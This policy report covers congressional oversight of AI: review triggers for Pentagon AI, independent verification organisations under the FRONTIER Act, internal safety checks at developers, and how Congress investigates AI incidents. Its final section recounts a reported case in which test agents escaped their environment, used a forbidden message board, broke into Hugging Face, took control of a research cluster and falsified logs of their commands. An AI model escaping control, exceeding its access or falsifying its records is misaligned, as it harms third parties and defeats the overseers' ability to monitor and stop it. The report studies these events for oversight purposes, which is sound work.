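A change of model would be a better trigger for renewed scrutiny. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes a Senate bill that would require a new review when a weapon's AI capabilities change significantly. The Pentagon already has a similar rule for counter-drone systems. A September memo from Hegseth bars the services from repeating a safety review unless "a material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo requires any official who rejects a request to sign an explanation, and officials who decide that a change is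 not material enough to review should have to do the same.

Model changes are fairly easy to detect. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon teams using AI to write or test software must now record which models and versions they use. The department could keep the same record for AI systems used in operations. The committee needs notice of a new version only if that version does worse in tests or gains new powers. If it were notified of every new version, members would soon stop reading the notices.

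A new use can be just as dangerous and is harder to see, because the software may stay the same. If the Army let its supply agent decide which units received ammunition first in a battle, neither the version record nor the budget would show it. The trigger should be a change in what the agent may do without human approval, or in which decisions depend on it.

Incidents should trigger a notice even when nobody is hurt, because the agent would still have used a soldier's login if the hospital had happened to have spare blood.

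A failed test gives the earliest warning. The first response should be a pause and a second test, not a budget cut, so that managers have no reason to avoid testing. If officials want to continue anyway, or if they skip the test, one of them should send the committee a signed explanation.

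## Setting up outside checks on AI developers

The controls on military AI all depend on a government budget or contract, so they don't apply to a developer that works with its own money. Legislators who want an independent view of such a company have to create a body to provide it or give an existing body new powers. They also have to decide whether that body can stop a model or only report on it.

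### Institutes, regulators and private verifiers

The table compares three existing bodies with two proposals. One is a new federal licensing agency for AI, which Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, supports. The other is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed private body that would check whether a developer controls its risks. The last column follows the FRONTIER Act, the bill pending in the House.

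| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) | New licensing agency | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The commerce secretary's decision | Ministers' decision | The AI Act | A new statute | A new statute and a federal licence |
| Access | By agreement | By agreement | By legal demand | As a condition of the licence | By legal right |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Can restrict its sale in the EU | Can refuse or withdraw the licence | None, but can refer a danger to the commerce secretary |
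| Who pays | Congress | The science department | The EU budget | Congress, fees or both | The developer |
| Who appoints | The Commerce Department | The science department | The European Commission | Usually the president, with Senate consent | The developer picks from licensed IVOs |
| Duty to report to the legislature | None in a statute of its own | None in a statute of its own | The Commission reports to Parliament | Whatever the statute requires | None |

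CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre, has the weakest legal basis. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, created it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A later secretary could therefore close it without asking Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with it voluntarily, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. Voluntary testing is quick to arrange, and a company may be more open with a body that cannot punish it, but the company can also withdraw when the results become awkward. Britain's AI Security Institute has the same strengths and weakness.

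The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have put CAISI into law. Roll Call reports that it would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, let CAISI keep the fees from licensing IVOs and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The centre's powers would have expired after those three years. According to DLA Piper, the commerce secretary would have appointed the director, so there would have been no Senate confirmation hearing.

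The EU has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The AI Act's main gap is that it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, when a powerful model can already do damage.

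A licensing agency would shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, which would have to show that its model is safe enough. That approach suits reactors and aircraft because engineers broadly agree on how to test them. They don't yet agree on how to test whether a company could lose control of a model, so an agency might refuse almost everyone or approve almost everyone. Officials could also use licences to punish a company in a political dispute, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. A licensing law should therefore list the permitted grounds for refusal and give applicants a quick appeal.

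Few other countries offer a tested model to copy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries from public information and finds that most were weaker on evaluation, verification and accountability than on institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

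The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
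| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

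Spending is a better test than revenue, because a company can build a dangerous model long before it earns much. But the bill requires both, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework.

The training threshold is a more serious problem because, like the same figure in the state laws, it already excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The bill requires a new under secretary of commerce for AI security to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking gains in computing efficiency into account, but allows the under secretary only to raise them. If a dangerous model could be trained with just 10²⁵ operations, officials could not bring it within the law. Congress should let them lower the threshold as well as raise it, or add a test based on what a model can do.

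### What developers would publish and report

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report would describe the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm counts only if the model helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count, so the bill adds no oversight of military AI.

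A large developer's safety framework would explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Covering internal use is valuable because companies often run their newest models themselves before anyone outside sees them. The developer would also send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

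Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The bill lists four kinds: theft of or tampering with model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the incident put lives in imminent danger, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million a day for each violation, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

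Companies could redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but would have to explain each redaction and give the under secretary the full version. This is a much stronger check than a system in which only the company knows what it removed.

The bill does less to help employees. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group ARI, objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and an employee could use that channel. But a company might break its own framework for months without causing such an incident, and nothing in the bill stops the company from firing an employee who reports the breach.

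### How an IVO would work

The annual compliance auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A company could therefore pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment because its framework is weak.

The assessment would work as follows:

1. An organisation applies to the under secretary for a licence and submits a plan of its tests, methods and staff. The under secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry.
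2. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO must disclose any material limit on its access.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe its response. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
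5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
6. If the IVO later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must say so within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check an earlier IVO's findings.

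Under the bill, an IVO would judge a model's safeguards acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but deciding whether better medicines justify that chance is a value judgment, which the bill would leave to a private company that the developer has hired. Congress could set a maximum level of risk for the worst harms, or at least require the under secretary to set one publicly, and leave the IVO to judge whether a model stays below it.

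### The power to stop a model

Only the commerce secretary could halt or restrict a model. He could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this in an emergency. The order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on fresh evidence. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

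A company could ask for a hearing within ten days, but the secretary or someone he chose would conduct it. No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. That is a heavy burden on a company that has done nothing wrong, though 45 days is a tolerable limit if the danger is real.

In return, the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, the research group that published O'Keefe's proposal for prior approval, says companies might want this because an earlier federal intervention relied on legally doubtful powers and gave the affected company no due process.

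The drawback is that nobody else could act if the secretary did nothing. His department is also charged with promoting American business, and Congress ended a similar double role for nuclear power in 1974. The secretary would have to consider an IVO's warning but would not have to answer it. He should have to send the committees written reasons whenever he declines to act on a warning.

### What Congress would learn

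If the secretary issued an emergency order, he would have three days to send a copy and his reasons to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and both judiciary committees. GAO would report every year on the market for IVOs and on their independence.

Congress would learn much less about ordinary incidents. From January 2028, the under secretary would send it one report a year, with the incidents combined and the companies' names removed. If there were six losses of control in a year, members could not tell whether six companies had one each or one company had all six. No committee would automatically receive the IVOs' full reports. A committee could still request or subpoena them, because the bill's exemption from freedom of information requests does not bind Congress. It would be simpler to give the committees the names and the full reports in closed session.

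The commerce secretary alone would appoint the under secretary, so the Senate would also lose its usual chance to examine the person in charge. An official who writes the rules, licenses the IVOs and receives the incident reports should need Senate confirmation.

### State laws and the gap in time

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set terms for their own purchases and enforce general laws such as those on fraud. The June draft would have restricted states for three years unless Congress renewed the measure, but the July bill has no end date.

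Supporters such as Representative Scott Peters, quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, want uniform standards rather than "a fifty-state patchwork". The three state laws are fairly similar, so they are less of a burden today than that phrase suggests, but more states may pass their own.

The timing is harder to defend. Suppose the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027. The limit on state laws has no delayed start, so California's incident reporting could end that day. The federal reporting system might not open until 28 August, 180 days later. Developers would not need a federal safety framework until March 2028. The duty to hire an IVO would begin later still, a year after the under secretary grants the first suitable licence. If that happened in March 2028, developers would have until March 2029 to hire an IVO, and its first report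 might not arrive until September 2029.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) warned about this kind of gap when she examined a proposal by OpenAI. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it has begun. The drafting also needs work, because the bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and a state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new.

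Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's revised version would leave stricter state laws in place and expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and which is one of the hardest things for outsiders to see. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, which could lose her the Republican votes she needs in the Senate.

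### What the developers want

Developers have published or circulated their own plans, which differ most on who can stop a model. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted annual outside audits, a permanent and better-funded CAISI, and federal rules that would replace state laws on the same risks.

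Khan calls the deadline rule "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". An overworked CAISI would be weakest when companies released the most models. She suggests a limited extension instead, which seems fair if CAISI has to explain the delay. OpenAI's objection to giving CAISI a veto has some merit, since one office with power over every release could hold up useful products for years. But the objection is weaker for the most dangerous models, because disclosure and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe.

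Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed. The confidential bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was more cautious. The government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The FRONTIER Act would instead let the secretary act first and defend the order later. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold in Anthropic's bill as an imminent risk of killing 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's.

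Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, and the company has promised to rewrite that wording. A committee should ask Anthropic which of its two proposals it now supports.

### The White House accord

The voluntary agreement of September 2026 between company heads and President Trump relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

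The White House has since set deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These dates are much earlier than any in the FRONTIER Act, and a company can learn something from an auditor even without a law. But the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first contracts may not match the standards. The accord also carries no legal penalty for a company that hires a friendly auditor or ignores the auditor's findings. The new committee chairs can test the promise in January by asking each company for its auditor's contract. The contract should show what the auditor may see, who pays the auditor, who receives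 the report and whether the company can stop its publication.

### Who pays the checker

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire an IVO "of its choice", as Policy Gradients puts it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. Licensing would keep out the worst IVOs, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one.

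The bill provides some protection by requiring rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of an IVO's funding. The under secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. That gives an IVO a reason to be strict, though it may take a disaster to reveal that an assessment was too lenient.

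Kalkar and colleagues would go further and have developers fund IVOs without choosing them. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex work. An administrator would choose and pay the IVO, and neither developers nor IVOs would have a say in running the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which the developer could not veto.

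One model for outside checks on AI developers is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American financial auditors and is funded by compulsory fees. It is only a partial precedent, because companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug regulation is a closer one, because drug companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews but cannot take an application to a more lenient regulator.

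A full fund may be excessive for a handful of companies. Congress could get most of the benefit by letting the under secretary assign an IVO to each developer and bill the developer for it. Khan suggests an even simpler alternative: because there are only roughly five frontier laboratories, government staff could assess them directly, and might start sooner and stay more independent. Congress would have to pay enough to hire those staff, which it has not done so far.

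### Expertise, standards and liability

Few people are qualified to do this work, and Kalkar and colleagues report that they overlap heavily with developers' staff and contractors. The two groups often share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter, so they can also share blind spots. A strict ban on links with the industry would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. More practical rules would bar evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their close family own shares, and make them wait before joining a company they have assessed. Another useful rule from financial auditing would stop an IVO from selling advice to the company it checks.

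Evaluators should also have to prove their skill. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip test samples into ordinary casework, so analysts don't know which samples are tests. An IVO's licensing body could test it the same way, using a model that contains a known fault.

Standards are a harder problem because money cannot produce them quickly. Khan notes that there is no agreed measure of loss of control or recursive self-improvement. She also cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of what companies must report. The FRONTIER Act may require more certainty than anyone can provide. Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find that every part of an IVO's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safeguards. An honest official might conclude that no plan meets that test. The duty to hire an IVO begins only after the first licence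 is granted, so very large developers might then never be assessed.

Congress could prevent this by having CAISI do the assessments until an IVO is ready. The licensing rules could also distinguish questions that have tested assessment methods from questions that don't. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to disclose when no reliable method exists and to be able to report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a developer could not get a clean result because records were missing. They also want each finding to apply only to a particular version and use of a system. That limit is right for a government department buying AI, because a model that is safe for drafting letters may be dangerous as a military agent.

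Their paper also objects to the focus on catastrophe because it leaves out everyday harms, such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. The authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from a larger market, but their objection is sound for public services. When Michigan's state auditors examined an automated unemployment benefits system, the agency relied on an outside developer for data and could not give the auditors complete or timely records. A purchasing contract could solve that problem without an IVO. The bodies that watch frontier developers should probably keep to the worst risks, at least until they have enough staff.

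The bill specifies when IVOs are liable but barely mentions developers, so liability remains unclear. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules would be protected even if its work was careless in other ways. Some protection makes sense, since few firms would risk a lawsuit over thousands of deaths for an assessment fee. But near-total immunity removes a strong reason to be careful. Congress could instead make IVOs liable for gross negligence up to a fixed sum and require them to carry insurance for that liability.

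The bill does not specify whether a good IVO report would help a developer defend itself in court. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which became law in May 2026, lets the state approve up to five IVOs and gives some evidential help in civil cases to companies that pass. This help may encourage companies to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient assessment more valuable to them. A federal law should treat a good report as evidence, but never proof, that the company took care.

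California has created a state system for approving IVOs but does not require developers to use one. Virginia is studying the idea. These schemes place few or no duties on developers, so they would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, and Congress could learn from them before it extends the IVO system beyond the largest companies.

### Where a check belongs inside a company

An outside body will see more if someone inside the company has the job of finding problems and the authority to raise them. Many developers' published plans have been weak on this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

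The study found that most of the frameworks lacked independent oversight of safety decisions. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. The vague wording matters for the FRONTIER Act's annual audit because it would be hard to show that a company had broken a commitment only to consider a step.

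The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice, and some of the frameworks may have improved since December 2025. Weak governance is easier to fix than weak science. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent.

The three places to put a check have different strengths.

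| | Board risk committee | Internal safety team | Resident outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Mostly what managers send it | Daily work, before anyone outside does | Much of the daily work, within an agreed scope |
| What it can do | Refuse a release, if the board gives it that power | Advise managers, or block a release if company rules allow | Report inside and outside the company |
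| Who can remove it | Whoever appoints the directors | Managers | The company, by ending access |
| What law can require | Independent directors, regular safety reports and recorded votes | A named senior officer, direct access to the board and protection from retaliation | A right of entry, full reports to a regulator and notice when access ends |
| What law cannot ensure | That directors understand the reports | That managers take the advice | That outsiders keep their distance |

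Among outside checks on a developer, a board committee has the most authority but usually the least information. American law already requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, and Congress could require a similar committee for AI risk. The requirement should cover private companies too, since a developer can become very large before it sells shares to the public. The committee's most useful duty would be to hold a recorded vote before the company releases or widely uses a model rated as dangerous in its own tests. Directors who voted could not later claim that they had not been told about the danger.

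An internal safety team knows the models best, but its members depend on the managers whose plans they may need to delay. The law can protect them from dismissal for reporting a danger and require the company to tell its board in writing whenever managers overrule the team. The FRONTIER Act does little of this. It would require a company's framework to describe its internal governance and the auditor to assess whether senior staff had real authority, but it would let the company choose the structure.

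### Resident outsiders

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began putting outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff from METR, the nonprofit that had assessed it that month, would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

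OpenAI's arrangement involves a wider range of people, so others are more likely to notice what one group misses. But if each group sees only its own subject, none may see how the problems fit together. Anthropic reduces that problem by giving METR broader access than its other evaluators, but this relies heavily on METR's judgement. METR also works with both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect both.

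The comparison with bank examiners overstates how independent these evaluators are. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot end their access or edit their reports. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs its goodwill, since it cannot do the work without access. Evaluators who share an office with engineers may also start to see a delay as the engineers do. These pressures can exist even when everyone acts in good faith. Kalkar and colleagues fear that such arrangements will make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal, and they report that disputes over publication have already begun.

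These arrangements are still worth having, because a visitor who comes twice a year can miss a lot. The law could strengthen them by giving residents a fixed term, which the company could end early only by sending the regulator its reason. Residents should rotate every few years, as bank examiners often do. The regulator should receive the full report when the company does, along with a list of every redaction and requested delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could demand an IVO's unredacted report, but nothing similar covers a resident who is not working for an IVO.

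The under secretary would also have to decide whether an organisation with staff inside a developer is independent enough to become that developer's IVO. The organisation would know the developer better than other candidates would, but part of its job would be to judge safeguards that its own staff had watched the developer build. The safer rule would be to appoint a different organisation as the IVO and let the residents give it evidence.

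## Investigating an AI incident

Evaluators who work inside a developer may be the first outsiders to notice an incident, but they don't work for the legislature. After a serious incident, legislators need their own account of what happened, who knew about it and what would prevent another. Congress has a good model for such investigations from the Second World War, and in 2026 it had several difficult cases to apply it to.

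### The Truman Committee

In March 1941, nine months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Senate created a special committee to investigate the defence programme and gave it $15,000. Its chairman was Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri. He spent more than half the money on the salary of his chief counsel, Hugh Fulton, a former federal prosecutor.

The Truman Committee's staff read contracts and letters from the public, visited army camps and factories, and questioned people privately before the senators held a hearing. Truman generally let the agency or company concerned check a draft report for factual errors. In 1943 the committee reported that a Curtiss-Wright plant in Ohio was selling the Army faulty aircraft engines. The committee's first members were five Democrats and two Republicans, and its reports under Truman were unanimous, so they were hard to dismiss as an attack on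 President Roosevelt or an attempt to protect him.

The budget grew to about $360,000 over three years. The usual estimate is that the committee saved $10 billion to $15 billion, or 3 to 5 per cent of the roughly $300 billion the country spent on the war. That is plausible for a programme put together in such a hurry, but nobody can audit the figure, because it depends on what the government would have spent without the committee. The faulty engines are firmer evidence that the committee was useful.

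Truman kept out of military strategy. He had studied a Civil War committee that interfered with Lincoln's generals, and he did not want to repeat its mistakes. In 1943 he also dropped his questions about a secret plant when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. The plant belonged to the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb. Truman's restraint helped the military trust him, but it left one of the war's most expensive projects with almost no scrutiny from Congress.

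The committee closed in 1948, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations took over its work. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, expects to chair that subcommittee from January, according to Connecticut Public's *Amid clash with U.S. attorney, Sen. Blumenthal says he won’t be ‘bullied’* (2026).

### The order of work

| Step | Choice to make | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
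| Preserve records | A letter, or a subpoena if the company may delete things | The demand covers a shorter period than the incident did |
| Request documents | Voluntary request or subpoena | The reply consists of links to what the company has already published |
| Interview staff in private | Voluntary interview or sworn deposition; joint or single-party staff | The company offers only people who were not there |
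| Obtain technical analysis | Government experts, outside experts or both | The company chooses the experts, the dates and the data |
| Hold a public hearing | Open or closed session; invitation or subpoena | Members ask questions that a document could have answered |
| Publish findings | One report or one from each party | The parties disagree about basic facts |
| Follow up | Who must act, and by when | Nobody has to reply to the recommendations |

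A committee that learns what the agencies know before it holds a hearing can tell when a witness leaves something out. Each step of an investigation also supplies questions for the next, although members may want to start with the hearing because it is the step that voters see. Hendrix and Jackson record that when Congress was preparing to question Nvidia's chief executive about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, wanted to hear from the FBI first.

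Joint investigations by both parties' staff are slower, because either side can object to a question or leak an answer. They are still usually the better choice, because a witness cannot give each party a different story. Using only one party's staff makes sense mainly when the other party refuses to investigate.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Painter said roughly 1,200 of them joined a message board that they were not supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the attack.

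OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the first message appeared on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw an agent using the board. OpenAI says it did not understand the implications at the time. It restarted the tests on 8 July, and its security staff did not link the company's agents to the breach until 20 July.

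The most thorough demand to preserve records came from the states. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues listed 11 categories of records for OpenAI to keep, including those on earlier intrusions, staff complaints about safeguards and everything about the unreleased model. They warned that courts could penalise the company if it failed to keep these records.

A demand like this should also ask for a working copy of the model, since investigators may need to rerun the test. Ordinary logs are not enough here, because some of the agents had falsified them. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had in places made it look as though they had run commands other than the ones they ran. Staff should ask for records from several separate systems and compare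 them.

### What Congress asked and what OpenAI answered

Members of Congress mostly wrote to OpenAI separately. On 31 July Representatives Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked for a briefing in a joint letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. On 10 August a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent 23 questions and asked for the agents' logs.

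OpenAI replied to Rep. Greg Casar on 31 August, mainly by pointing to already public reports and presentations. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs. He also listed other omissions, including the instructions it gave the agents, what happened to the data they took, and whether it had told any government agency.

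Two senators sent letters on 9 September. One of them, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, asked 16 questions and requested records by 1 October. He mainly accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue even though it knew its agents were misbehaving. He also objected that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model involved.

In his own letter, Sen. Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked seven questions and requested answers by 24 September. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped, and for an explanation of how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that its agents left on public websites. He also asked whether the company had restricted its outside reviewers, and why it had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, that it admitted was harder to monitor. His last question was when the safety committee of OpenAI's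 board had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's advice. That question is especially useful because the answer would show whether the company's own checks had worked.

OpenAI publicly responded to the Senate inquiries that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging*. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal appears to have published a full reply from the company. OpenAI has since voluntarily disclosed more. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) counts 19 published cases, and OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations.

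| Question | What is public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI know? | A team saw the message board in late May | Whom the team told, and who approved the tests in July |
| How many other incidents were there? | 19 published cases by mid-October | Whether the list is complete |
| What happened after 13 July? | Agents gained full control of a research cluster | What they did with it |
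| Did OpenAI restrict the outside review? | Reviewers had six days and looked mostly at one week | Whether OpenAI refused any request |
| Did OpenAI follow its own safety policy? | Its reply to Casar did not say | How it had rated the models' risk, and whether the required safeguards were in place |

The facts about the research cluster come from OpenAI's own report, as quoted by Platformer. They may be the most serious in the table, because agents with that much control could have interfered with the company's ability to stop them.

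Most of these requests had little force. Casar and Blumenthal belonged to the minority party, and companies often ignore the minority. The Reuters report *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*, published in The Straits Times, says that major companies and the Trump administration had for two years ignored such investigations or withheld documents from them. Hawley chaired his subcommittee, so he was better placed to seek a subpoena, but he too began with a letter.

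A voluntary request is a sensible start if the committee sets a date after which it will compel an answer. In a separate inquiry, Blumenthal had written three times to the head of the Federal Communications Commission without a reply. After the November elections he wrote again and enclosed instructions for producing the records. According to TV Technology's *Democratic Senator Sends Warning to FCC Chairman Carr* (2026), he asked for the first documents by 30 November and threatened "alternative measures" if they did not arrive by 4 January, the day after his party takes control.

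New York's city council had only partial success using subpoenas to bring AI companies to a hearing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify on 5 October only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend even after the council issued a subpoena.

### Getting an independent technical analysis

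The only outside experts known to have examined the incident in detail were two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment from OpenAI. Their report corrected an early assumption by the attorneys general, who had written that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The researchers found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how OpenAI was scoring them. This finding affects the choice of remedy, because locking up the answers would not have removed that motive.

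But OpenAI set the terms of the review. The reviewers could not question the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, according to Hawley's letter. They also did not examine how OpenAI handled its own investigation, so their report cannot show when managers knew. They relied on AI to help read the records and could not rule out errors.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say no government agency has both the mandate and the skill to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. Until one exists, a committee could subpoena the records itself and hire specialists to read them. Those specialists would work for Congress, and the company could not limit them to one week.

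GAO can also run its own tests. In spring 2026, at Senator Maggie Hassan's request, its investigators secretly tested whether four public chatbots would help plan an attack. They got past the safeguards on each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the products. GAO could not have tested OpenAI's internal model this way because the public has no access to it.

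### The Senate hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, one day before OpenAI's documents were due. The senators did not have the documents, and Sam Altman, the OpenAI chief executive who could have explained them, had declined to attend.

The hearing still gave the public a clear account of the attack from people who understood it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, also warned that models had begun to reason in ways humans could not fully read. But no witness could tell the senators who at OpenAI had approved the July tests.

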